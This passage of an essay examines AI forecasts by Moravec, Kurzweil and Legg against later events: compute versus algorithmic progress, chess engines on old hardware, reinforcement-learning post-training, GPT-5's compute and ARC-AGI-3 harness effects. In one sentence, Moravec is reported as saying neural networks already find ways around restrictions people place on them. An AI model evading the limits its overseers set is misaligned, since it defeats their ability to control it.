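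With both changes together, efficiency improved 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12 by 3.7, so these improvements seem to overlap as well. The scale was tiny, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. But if the result holds even roughly, the forecasters and their critics, who argued about machines and learning algorithms, both left out the choice of better training text, which produced much of the measured gain.

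### Modern chess programs on old computers

Running modern software on old hardware can test McCarthy's claim that old computers lacked only the right program. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) does this for chess with Stockfish 8, a strong modern program that searches through possible moves as Deep Blue did. The paper simulates slower hardware by limiting the number of positions Stockfish can examine, rather than using a real 1990s machine. It reports 10,000 simulated matches of Stockfish against slower versions of itself and various older programs, and converts the results into millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

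Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 desktop processor of 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, so with the right program an ordinary computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. Moravec estimated Deep Blue's power as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much as Stockfish needed, but the comparison is loose because Deep Blue had special chess chips. The author estimates that modern software has a 100- to 1,000-fold advantage over the ordinary chess programs of the time, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

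A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish a rating of about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common desktop processor in 1997. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports the reverse experiment, in which an old program called Rebel 6 played Stockfish on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games. The result shows that Stockfish is clearly the better program, but not how much extra speed Rebel would have needed to match it.

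Other fields have produced similar results. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider on programs that work out whether a long logical formula can be true. New programs on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s did on computers from 2019. In an older survey that Hernandez and Brown cite, Katja Grace looked at chess, Go, physics simulations and several other problems. She found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware had, but warned that people tend to measure fields where progress has been fast.

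McCarthy was therefore right that a better program can replace a great deal of speed. But 68 MIPS is still about 70 times the speed of the 1 MIPS machines he had in mind, and the advantage of modern chess software shrinks on slower computers. It was smaller on the 386 than on its successor, the 486. The write-up of the Stockfish test predicts that improvements at such speeds will soon run out, because a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm.

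Programs based on neural networks do worse on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, and the larger networks might not run on such a machine. These tests also cover only running a finished program. A network trained on modern computers could be copied to a 486, but nobody could have trained it in 1994.

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy reproduced a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits. According to Ho and colleagues, he cut its error rate by 60% using modern training techniques, without making the network larger. These techniques would have helped the researchers of 1989 a great deal if they had known them and had enough computing power for the training.

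Experiments that run modern algorithms on old computers don't show whether researchers at the time could have discovered those algorithms. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* calls these experiments "time-travel results" and says that people misread them, because they measure how well an algorithm works once it exists, not how much computing power people used to find it. He argues that if the price of computing had never fallen, researchers could not have afforded to find most of the clever ideas.

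If his argument is right, much of the algorithms' share in the table is an indirect effect of hardware. This is plausible for neural networks, where small tests often mislead, but nobody can rerun history with expensive computers to see how many ideas would be missing. The experiments therefore support McCarthy's view that a good program could have run on an old machine, but they do not show whether anyone could have found that program using such a machine.

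### The dispute over credit

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for computing power in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use more computation outperform methods that build in human knowledge in the long run. *Measuring hardware overhang* summarises him as saying that growth in computation is worth orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. Taken literally, the figure for algorithms cannot be right, because Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain from algorithms on a single task.

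The commenter who objected to time-travel results uses the lesson in a more defensible way. He says that when compute is scarce, researchers turn to hand-made adjustments that bring a small fixed gain at best and have no lasting value. The results of Gundlach and colleagues partly support this claim, because most of the changes they tested helped little and the gains from the most valuable ones grew with scale. But people designed the Transformer, and buying more chips for LSTMs would have been a much worse use of the money.

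The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton, that successful learning systems still depend on a great deal of human ingenuity, including in the design of the networks. Patel and Han's account of recent research supports him. They think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that barely shows up when efficiency is measured at small scale. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and researchers have to find ways around this before the extra chips are useful. Sutton can reply that the researchers' ingenuity went into using more computation, as he recommended, which leaves the two positions fairly close.

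Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery" makes it harder to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hernandez and Brown quote a passage, for example, in which the designers of GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, explain that theory favoured sparse networks, in which many connections are missing, but that existing hardware was good at calculations on dense blocks of numbers. They looked for a design that would use some sparsity and still run well on that hardware.

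In chess, neural networks can beat Stockfish 8 on modern machines with graphics chips, but Stockfish works better on an old processor. The better algorithm depends on the computer, so a researcher who rejected the neural approach in 1994 would have been right about the machines of the day. Researchers may since have rejected other good methods because no affordable chip ran them well, and the efficiency estimates cannot include methods that nobody scaled up.

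## How the forecasts came out and what that proves

Graphics chips are also the fairest test of the hardware forecasts, because they do the most arithmetic an ordinary buyer can get for about $1,000. In 1998 Moravec expected a home computer at that price to reach 10^14 operations per second, his estimate for the brain, in the 2020s.

### What $1,000 buys

In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for video games, at a list price of $999. It has 10,752 arithmetic units. Each can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, at up to 2.62 billion cycles a second, so the card's peak speed on ordinary 32-bit numbers is

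10,752 × 2 × 2.62 × 10^9 = 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

That is slightly more than half of Moravec's figure. The card's specialised circuits exceed 10^14 on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most neural networks.

Moravec's data ended in 1997 with 119 MIPS per $1,000. The card is about 470,000 times as fast, so the computing power available at this price doubled nearly 19 times in 28 years, or once every 18 months. This is the middle rate of those he considered, and it implied that the brain-scale home computer would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

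The comparison is generous to Moravec in some ways. The $999 pays for a card, not a whole computer, and peak speed is reached only when thousands of arithmetic units all have work to do at once. Moravec met this problem in 1992 with his 4,096 processors. But the dollar has also lost value since 1998. Branwen (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, converts $1,000 of 1998 to about $2,229, which would buy two of these cards, with a combined peak of slightly more than 10^14 FLOP/s.

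The growth was also uneven. Nvidia's RTX 3080, released in September 2020, offered 3.0 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $699, so 32-bit computing power per dollar rose by only about a third over the next four years. Moravec was roughly right about the average over three decades, but extrapolating from the last few years alone would give much longer doubling times.

Kurzweil's 1992 hardware forecast failed. He expected a personal machine to do 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by 2012, but in 2025 the Nvidia card was still about 360 times too slow. Low-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Part of the gap comes from his higher estimate of the brain's computing power, but his main error was assuming that speed would double every nine months. Legg's scenario for the early 2020s was too optimistic for a similar reason. It had desktop computers running at 10^15 FLOP/s, about 18 times the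 speed of the card.

### Whether Moravec predicted AI for 2010

In a 2021 essay against forecasting AI from the brain's computing power, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. The date comes from a sentence about hardware in Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that, if the trend held, $10 million supercomputers would before 2010 reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate at the time for the brain, and $1,000 personal computers would reach it by 2030. That 10,000-fold fall in price over twenty years means computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months.

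Both halves of that prediction came true early. Virginia Tech's cluster of Macintosh computers reached the required speed in November 2003 for about $5.2 million, and the Nvidia card had more than five times that speed in 2025. Neither half was a claim that anybody would know how to program such a machine.

The book's dates for AI itself are later. Page 68 has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028, though readers disagree about whether it refers to intelligent machines or only to the computing power of a personal computer. Moravec also expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038. He thought the robots of that time would reason far better than people and see and move as well as people.

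Moravec's dates for AI changed over the next decade. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* (1995) that Moravec expected universal robots capable of complex work by 2010, conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040. In 1998 Moravec put the last human abilities "another half century" away, in the late 2040s. So his date for the hardware stayed near 2030, but he put full human ability fifty years away in both 1988 and 1998. Sources therefore credit him with different dates. Branwen gives 2040, while an article in the Argentine outlet Infobae has 2028 in its headline.

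### The forecasts of ability

Moravec withdrew from public life in the 2000s and turned down interviews for years. In July 2026, New York magazine published a profile of him by the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, which Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) describes. Kagan-Kans asked whether his 1988 prediction still held. Moravec, then 77, answered that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

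The robots Hans Moravec forecast are late. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of what appears to be the same interview, he considers his robot vacuum cleaner the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a conversation between the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo that November. Erdil expected that by 2027 AI systems would be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Moravec had forecast that universal robots would do far more than that by 2010.

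Machines could hold a conversation sooner than Moravec had expected. In 1998 he listed both social interaction and hand-eye coordination among the last abilities machines would acquire. Written conversation is only part of social interaction, but people were discussing their problems with ChatGPT well before any robot could reliably fold shirts.

Whether AI has reached human level overall depends on the definition, but by a demanding one it had not done so by late 2026. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil saw about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI ability would explode before 2029 and leave machines more competent than any human expert. Their dates differ widely, but both are in the future. The clear rejections that AI agents' research papers received in 2026 are also consistent with AI not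 yet having reached human level overall.

Legg's most likely year, 2025, has passed, but his 90% range runs until 2036. Kurzweil's date of about 2030 for the software could also still prove right. His prediction of how the software would be built looks worse, because none of the leading language models was built by joining models of several hundred brain regions.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
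|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*: 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met in 2003 |
| *Mind Children*: the same power for $1,000 | 2030 | Met early |
| Moravec (1998): 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | Just over half, at peak 32-bit speed |
| Kurzweil (1992): 2 × 10^16 in a personal machine | 2012 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Moravec (1995): universal robots | 2010 | Missed |
| Legg (2009): human-level AI | 2025 most likely; 2018 to 2036 | Most likely year missed, range open |
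| Kurzweil (2001): the software of intelligence | About 2030 | Open |
| Moravec (1988 and 1998): machines that match people at everything | 2038 to late 2040s | Open |

Branwen remembers a more impressive set of dates from Legg's blog, with a first generalist system around 2019, agents at roughly human level around 2025 and full human-level AI by 2030. The forecast that Legg published at the end of 2009 has no such sequence. The dates Branwen remembers fit events closely, but he was speaking from memory in 2024, when he already knew how the first of them had turned out.

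### Running a mind and training one

The forecasters estimated what it takes to run a mind. The companies that built language models spent their money on training them, and the two quantities are far apart. GPT-3 needs about two operations per connection to produce one token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. If a home computer with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second had enough memory to hold the network, it could produce nearly 290 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. To train GPT-3, the same computer would need

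3.1 × 10^23 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP/s = 3.1 × 10^9 seconds,

which is about a hundred years.

Treating a human upbringing as training might rescue the comparison. Thirty years are about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain that does 10^14 operations per second would do 9.5 × 10^22 in that time. GPT-3's training used 3.3 times as many. The largest training runs kept growing after that. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for leading models, a run of GPT-3's size in 2020 would grow to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 2023.

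| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Operations in thirty years | GPT-3's training, as a multiple | A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 9.5 × 10^22 | 3.3 | 210 |
| 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 0.33 | 21 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's high estimate) | 9.5 × 10^25 | 0.0033 | 0.21 |

On Moravec's estimate, GPT-3 had already used more computation than a person's brain does in its first thirty years, and it was not a human-level mind. On Bostrom's high estimate, it had used a third of one percent as much as the brain does in that time. Someone who accepts the second row could say that laboratories passed the computation of a human upbringing between 2020 and 2023, about when the general public started to notice these systems. But the result depends on which row is chosen, so the matching dates are not a confirmation.

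The networks also use their computation differently from people, learning from far more text. Someone reading ten words a second nonstop for thirty years would get through 9.5 billion words, about 3% of the number of tokens in GPT-3's training text. A child learns to speak from far fewer words, and also learns physical skills that GPT-3 did not, such as walking and catching a ball.

Moravec had foreseen the difference in kind when he imagined a factory computer that would do the learning for all its robots. Such a computer, if 1,000 times as powerful as a brain-scale one, could train GPT-3 in 36 days. But he never used the idea to forecast a date. A company that can afford a thousand $1,000 machines doesn't have to wait for a single one to match the brain, which is largely why GPT-3 appeared before the brain-scale home computer did. Events therefore didn't quite follow the order he had predicted,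 with cheap hardware first and serious work on AI afterward.

### Whether a brain estimate can date anything

Yudkowsky's essay mainly criticized a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that used several biological quantities to estimate the compute needed for AI and arrived at a median date of about 2050. He objected to the method regardless of the date it produced. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers obviously use energy in different ways. He argued that they use computation in different ways too, and that people find the comparison of computation more persuasive only because they know less about it.

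His other point was that knowledge can replace compute. In symbols, the compute that AI requires is

required compute = brain estimate × k,

where k depends on how good the available algorithms are. The date then becomes

year = brain-scale year + doubling time × log2(k).

Even with a perfect brain estimate, nobody can predict the date without some idea of k. Yudkowsky gives an example of how far knowledge can move that date. An estimate based on the computation that evolution used is about ten billion times higher than one based on training a neural network, because people use a little knowledge of optimisation that natural selection lacked. At 18 months per doubling, that difference is 33 doublings, or about fifty years.

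Shulman, who had questioned Legg's confidence in 2009, defended the use of hardware in forecasts in a reply. He wrote that compute had grown by many powers of ten over the history of AI, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He argued that a forecast should use compute, labour and time together, but give compute the most attention because it had changed the most. In his view, compute also helps indirectly, because it allows more experiments and makes it worthwhile to develop algorithms that need a lot of it.

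Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a constant number of researchers does not keep algorithms constant, because researchers produce new ideas every year and the ideas accumulate. No plausible amount of extra compute would have turned a scripted chatbot of the 1960s into GPT-3. Shulman's argument is still useful for short extrapolations, where the number of researchers and the rate of new ideas probably will not change much. It is less useful for a forecast made decades ahead, before anyone has found the method that will eventually use the compute.

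Several people defended brain estimates more modestly. If, for example, k probably lies between 1/1,000 and 1,000, the formula gives a range of thirty years, which is wide but better than nothing. Yudkowsky had called brain-based forecasting a trick that never works, but he had not said what had worked better. One critic thought such forecasts had done fairly well compared with the alternatives, and that Moravec's 1988 views looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's views from ten years later.

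They are right that a rough estimate can be informative. But the "build it" objection still applies in a different form, because the range for k is an estimate of how hard the algorithm is to find and how efficient it will be, and the retina provides no evidence about either.

### A right date for a wrong reason

Moravec expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules, each for a particular ability. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks a few doors away from him at Carnegie Mellon, and Moravec thought they were a dead end. According to Huxiu, he compared them to a cargo cult, whose followers build control towers and aeroplanes out of bamboo and hope that real cargo will arrive, because he thought Hinton was copying a structure he did not understand. Infobae reports that Moravec was astonished that Hinton's "silly ideas", as he called them, had passed the Turing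 test overnight.

Branwen had made nearly the same complaint about Moravec. Both men thought it absurd to build something that merely resembles a brain, in size or structure, and wait for intelligence to appear. As Kagan-Kans points out, Hinton did not know enough about the brain to model it accurately. Nobody else did either, but the networks still worked.

The person best known for predicting that compute would lead to the algorithm had rejected the algorithm it led to. This counts against his understanding of AI but only partly against the compute-first view, which is that researchers will find something that works, whether or not the forecaster knows what it is. His rejection did affect the rest of his forecast, because he expected people to write the modules and therefore to decide the machines' goals. In the interview, he said that neural networks already find ways around the restrictions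 people put on them.

Kagan-Kans calls the method crude because it relied on a doubtful estimate of the brain's computing power and assumed a steady growth rate, when the actual rate turned out to be erratic. But he thinks the emphasis on computing power was brilliant. Moravec himself attributed the success partly to luck.

A forecast that gets the date right can greatly improve the odds of the view behind it and still leave that view improbable. Suppose that, on the compute-first view, there is a 50% chance that machines will learn to converse fluently between 2015 and 2035, and that someone who thinks hardware is irrelevant spreads the chance evenly over two centuries, which leaves 10% for those twenty years. When it happens in that period, the odds in favour of the compute-first view rise fivefold. A sceptic who had put them at 1 to 20 should now put them at 1 to 4.

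Even this is too generous if people remember only the forecasters who did well. If twenty people each pick a decade of the century at random, the chance that at least one of them picks the right one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Many people have made forecasts about AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed the early record and concluded that some of the first researchers, though not all, had thought around 1956 that human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Those forecasts were wrong, and they are left out when people remember only the successes. Moravec's own record should include the universal robots he forecast for 2010 as well as the computer he forecast for 2030.

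However, he gave a reason for his date, and that reason had other implications, mainly that abilities would improve as programs got more compute. Researchers could test this without waiting for 2028. The scaling experiments of 2017 to 2022 are much better evidence for his reasoning than a date is, because they varied compute over many powers of ten and measured the result each time.

### People who changed their minds

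Branwen changed his mind gradually. He told Patel that the image networks of 2011 and 2012 first made him wonder whether they were an isolated success or whether Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had been right. He then watched researchers train on one graphics chip, then two, then eight, while the datasets grew and the same kind of network was used in one field after another. GPT-2 shook him in 2019. He regarded GPT-3 as "the crucial test" because it was one of the largest increases in scale anyone had tried and was not limited to a narrow task such as Go. If scaling was an illusion, the results should have been dull. When he saw the paper's chart of how well the network picked up tasks from a few examples, he decided that the forecasters had been right.

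Other people who read the same paper compared GPT-3 with the best systems built for a single task, saw that it often scored lower, and concluded that scaling worked badly. Branwen compared it with GPT-2, which is the relevant comparison for judging what more compute does to a given method.

In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what the new language models could do, and took a post at OpenAI that was extended to two years. He still doesn't know of any principle that should have led him to predict this progress. Kurzweil had predicted it, but he made so many other confident claims, such as a Singularity around 2045, that Aaronson could not believe there was a sound method behind them. Aaronson adds that Yudkowsky had expected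 someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and that the scaling of neural networks surprised them both.

Aaronson now thinks his mistake was to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change. He had thought of his position as radical uncertainty, but in practice it meant expecting everything to stay much the same. In 2014 it had occurred to him that one could train a far better chatbot on all the text on the Internet, but he assumed the experts had some good reason for not trying.

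Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, commented on Aaronson's post that specialists had thought they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory suggested such progress was impossible with any foreseeable method. He concluded that they had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. This is a problem for the sceptics who wanted theory to come first, because the existing theory wrongly suggested that the progress could not happen.

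Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had not resolved his conflicting views of Kurzweil's predictions. Some seemed to him wildly optimistic and based on little more than the observation that some things grow exponentially. But many of Kurzweil's past predictions had proved accurate, and his record was better than Norvig's. Norvig therefore trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own, and over the years he had moved towards Kurzweil's side.

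## Whether today's scaled systems still lack the right learning algorithm

Norvig, Aaronson and Branwen all moved towards the forecasters. But Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was later chief scientist of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, think that scaling will not be enough, even though their work helped make the case for it. Both accept that large networks can do a great deal, but they think that the way these networks learn lacks something that people have. Sutton thinks squirrels have it too. This is a weaker form of the old objection that nobody had the learning algorithm, since these critics say only that the current one is incomplete.

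### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because putting more data and compute into a bigger network reliably gave better results. But the data are finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

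Some readers took this to mean that progress would stop. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that current methods would keep producing improvements but "something important" would still be missing, so better test scores alone don't refute his claim.

Sutskever thinks today's models lack the ability to generalise, or to apply what they have learned to new situations. His example is a programming assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second, although the same model does very well on hard tests. He compares the model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing training tasks that resemble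 the tests they want to look good on.

Sutskever concludes that people may simply have a better learning method than today's AI systems. He accepts that evolution could account for most of what people learn about seeing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

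He has ideas about the method but will not discuss them in public, so nobody can check them. His broader claim would be wrong if a model trained by current methods could learn an unfamiliar job with as little practice and supervision as a person needs. He has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company has raised $3 billion to do something different from its larger rivals.

Sutskever's account of the past is close to the compute-first view. He says that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thinks the bottleneck is now ideas. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates with about two of today's. Patel objected that people recognised the Transformer's importance only after it had worked at larger and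 larger scales. A laboratory with fifty new ideas might need a lot of compute to find out which one is the next Transformer, as the history of shortcut connections also suggests.

### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

The main change in method since 2024 is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It comes after a model has learned to predict text. Laboratories call that earlier stage pre-training, though it has little to do with the layer-by-layer method of 2006, and they call everything after it post-training. A simple version works like this:

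1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each of which may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final answer.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average score for that problem from the score of each attempt.
4. Backpropagation shifts the connection strengths to make every token in the above-average attempts more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely.
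5. The model moves on to other problems, and the process repeats.

In symbols, each attempt changes the strengths in proportion to

(r − average r) × gradient of log p(attempt),

where r is the score and p(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to everything it wrote. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

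The model must therefore already succeed some of the time. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If its chance is one in 10,000, that figure falls to under 0.1%. This is probably why the method did little for language until models had become good at predicting text. The update rule belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which Sutton helped to invent long before large language models existed. Like backpropagation, it became much more useful once researchers had large enough models to apply it to.

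Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute for the information it provides. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, and only about 0.08 bits on average when one attempt in a hundred succeeds. In pre-training, the network gets the correct answer after every token, though much of that information is of little use, such as which name a writer happened to choose. Sutskever repeats reports that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but he hesitates to call this scaling and would rather ask whether it is the most productive use of the compute.

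A value function might make reinforcement learning more productive. If a model could judge after 1,000 steps that an approach was hopeless, it could learn from the mistake without waiting for the final score. Sutskever expects laboratories to use value functions for this, but he doesn't think they are what today's systems lack, and he says that anything they make possible can be done more slowly without them.

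Whether newer post-training techniques amount to a new algorithm or another way to use compute depends on the period. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques that let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million. The change of method cuts the total cost about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million.

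After that, the growth came from compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, post-training would catch up in eight months, and each further tripling would then require more additional compute than all of pre-training. The techniques were a real discovery, but the gains from scaling them up with little extra compute could not last long.

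### GPT-5 and the case against larger networks

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the critics' best example of progress without a larger training run. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If that trend had continued, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the news site Transformer. That is more than 3,000 times the compute used for GPT-3.

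GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic, which was a disaster from OpenAI's point of view. But scaling up pre-training still brought the expected gain. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its scores were on the trend or slightly above it. Other methods, however, brought a larger gain for less money.

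Epoch AI gives practical reasons for OpenAI's choice. The new techniques needed a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. They also needed problems to train the model on, which OpenAI did not yet have, and competition left it little time. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once these difficulties were solved.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. So although GPT-5 is good evidence that a larger network is not always the best use of compute, it is poor evidence that compute had become less important, because much of the compute was used to search for better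 methods.

### Learning from experience

Sutton thinks the mistake came earlier, when laboratories decided to start from human text. In *Richard Sutton*, his 2025 conversation with Patel, he argues that a language model learns what a person said in some situation, not what will happen in the world. An agent that learns by reinforcement from its own experience can test what it has learned against what happens next. He says a language model in conversation has no such check, because it has no goal and receives no signal about whether what it said was right.

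Patel replied that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton answered that it cannot be a substantive one, because predictions don't influence which tokens arrive. Patel then pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, saying they had evidently acquired the goal of solving problems. Sutton considered mathematics a special case, closer to planning, because one can calculate the consequences of assumptions, whereas in the physical world one has to learn them.

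Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel said that children start by imitating adults. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but thought imitation was a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

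Patel's main proposal was a compromise in which a model learns first from text and then from experience. Learning from text makes the model capable enough to succeed sometimes, which reinforcement learning requires. Sutton admitted that nothing rules this out in principle. But he said that in every earlier case, researchers who began with human knowledge became locked into that approach and lost to those who used methods that scale better. He expects the same to happen to language models once they run out of text.

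Patel later took the compromise further, saying in a follow-up that StationLM transcribes that imitation "is just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. The comparison leaves out an important difference: in imitation, the network is given the right token whatever it guessed, while in reinforcement learning it receives only a score for its own guess. Imitation is much more efficient, but it needs somebody who already knows the answer.

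Sutton's prediction is at least testable. It would be wrong if systems that start from text and then learn from experience keep outperforming those that learn from experience alone, including at tasks in the physical world. The mixed approach is well ahead in mathematics and programming, but he would say it should do best in those subjects.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, comes closer to what both critics have in mind. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal of each game by playing it. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported at its launch in March 2026 that people could solve all the games, while the best AI scored 0.26%.

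| Date | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best AI at launch | Launch test | 0.26% |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

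A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a condensed version.

OpenAI had found the same effect with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the company, Sol had settled an old conjecture in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet it did badly at these simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the test conditions. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

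These differences make it easy to exaggerate the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for a single generation. The adapter made more difference than reasoning did, since Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat its own best Standard score by 34 points. Astra's Standard scores were also erratic, at 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 35.2% with none.

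The results are a problem for Sutskever's argument, because ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

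But Astra came to the games after a vast amount of training, while the people had no special preparation. Anyone could play some of the games online from March, so Sutskever's suspicion about training tasks that resemble tests applies to this test too. The games used for scoring were not the public ones, so Astra could not simply have memorised them, but it could have been trained on similar games. A better test of his claim would use a kind of task that nobody knew about when the model was trained.

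Sutton told Patel that language models don't make predictions in any substantive sense, because they are not surprised when something unexpected happens and do not adjust. Astra's behaviour counts against this. In a separate trial, where it could write and run code, it built a program that modelled the moving guards in a maze game and compared its predictions with what happened. Sutton could reply that nothing in the network changed. The corrections were in the notes and programs, and Astra would start the next game with the same connection strengths as before.

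When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence to around this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores partly to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks.

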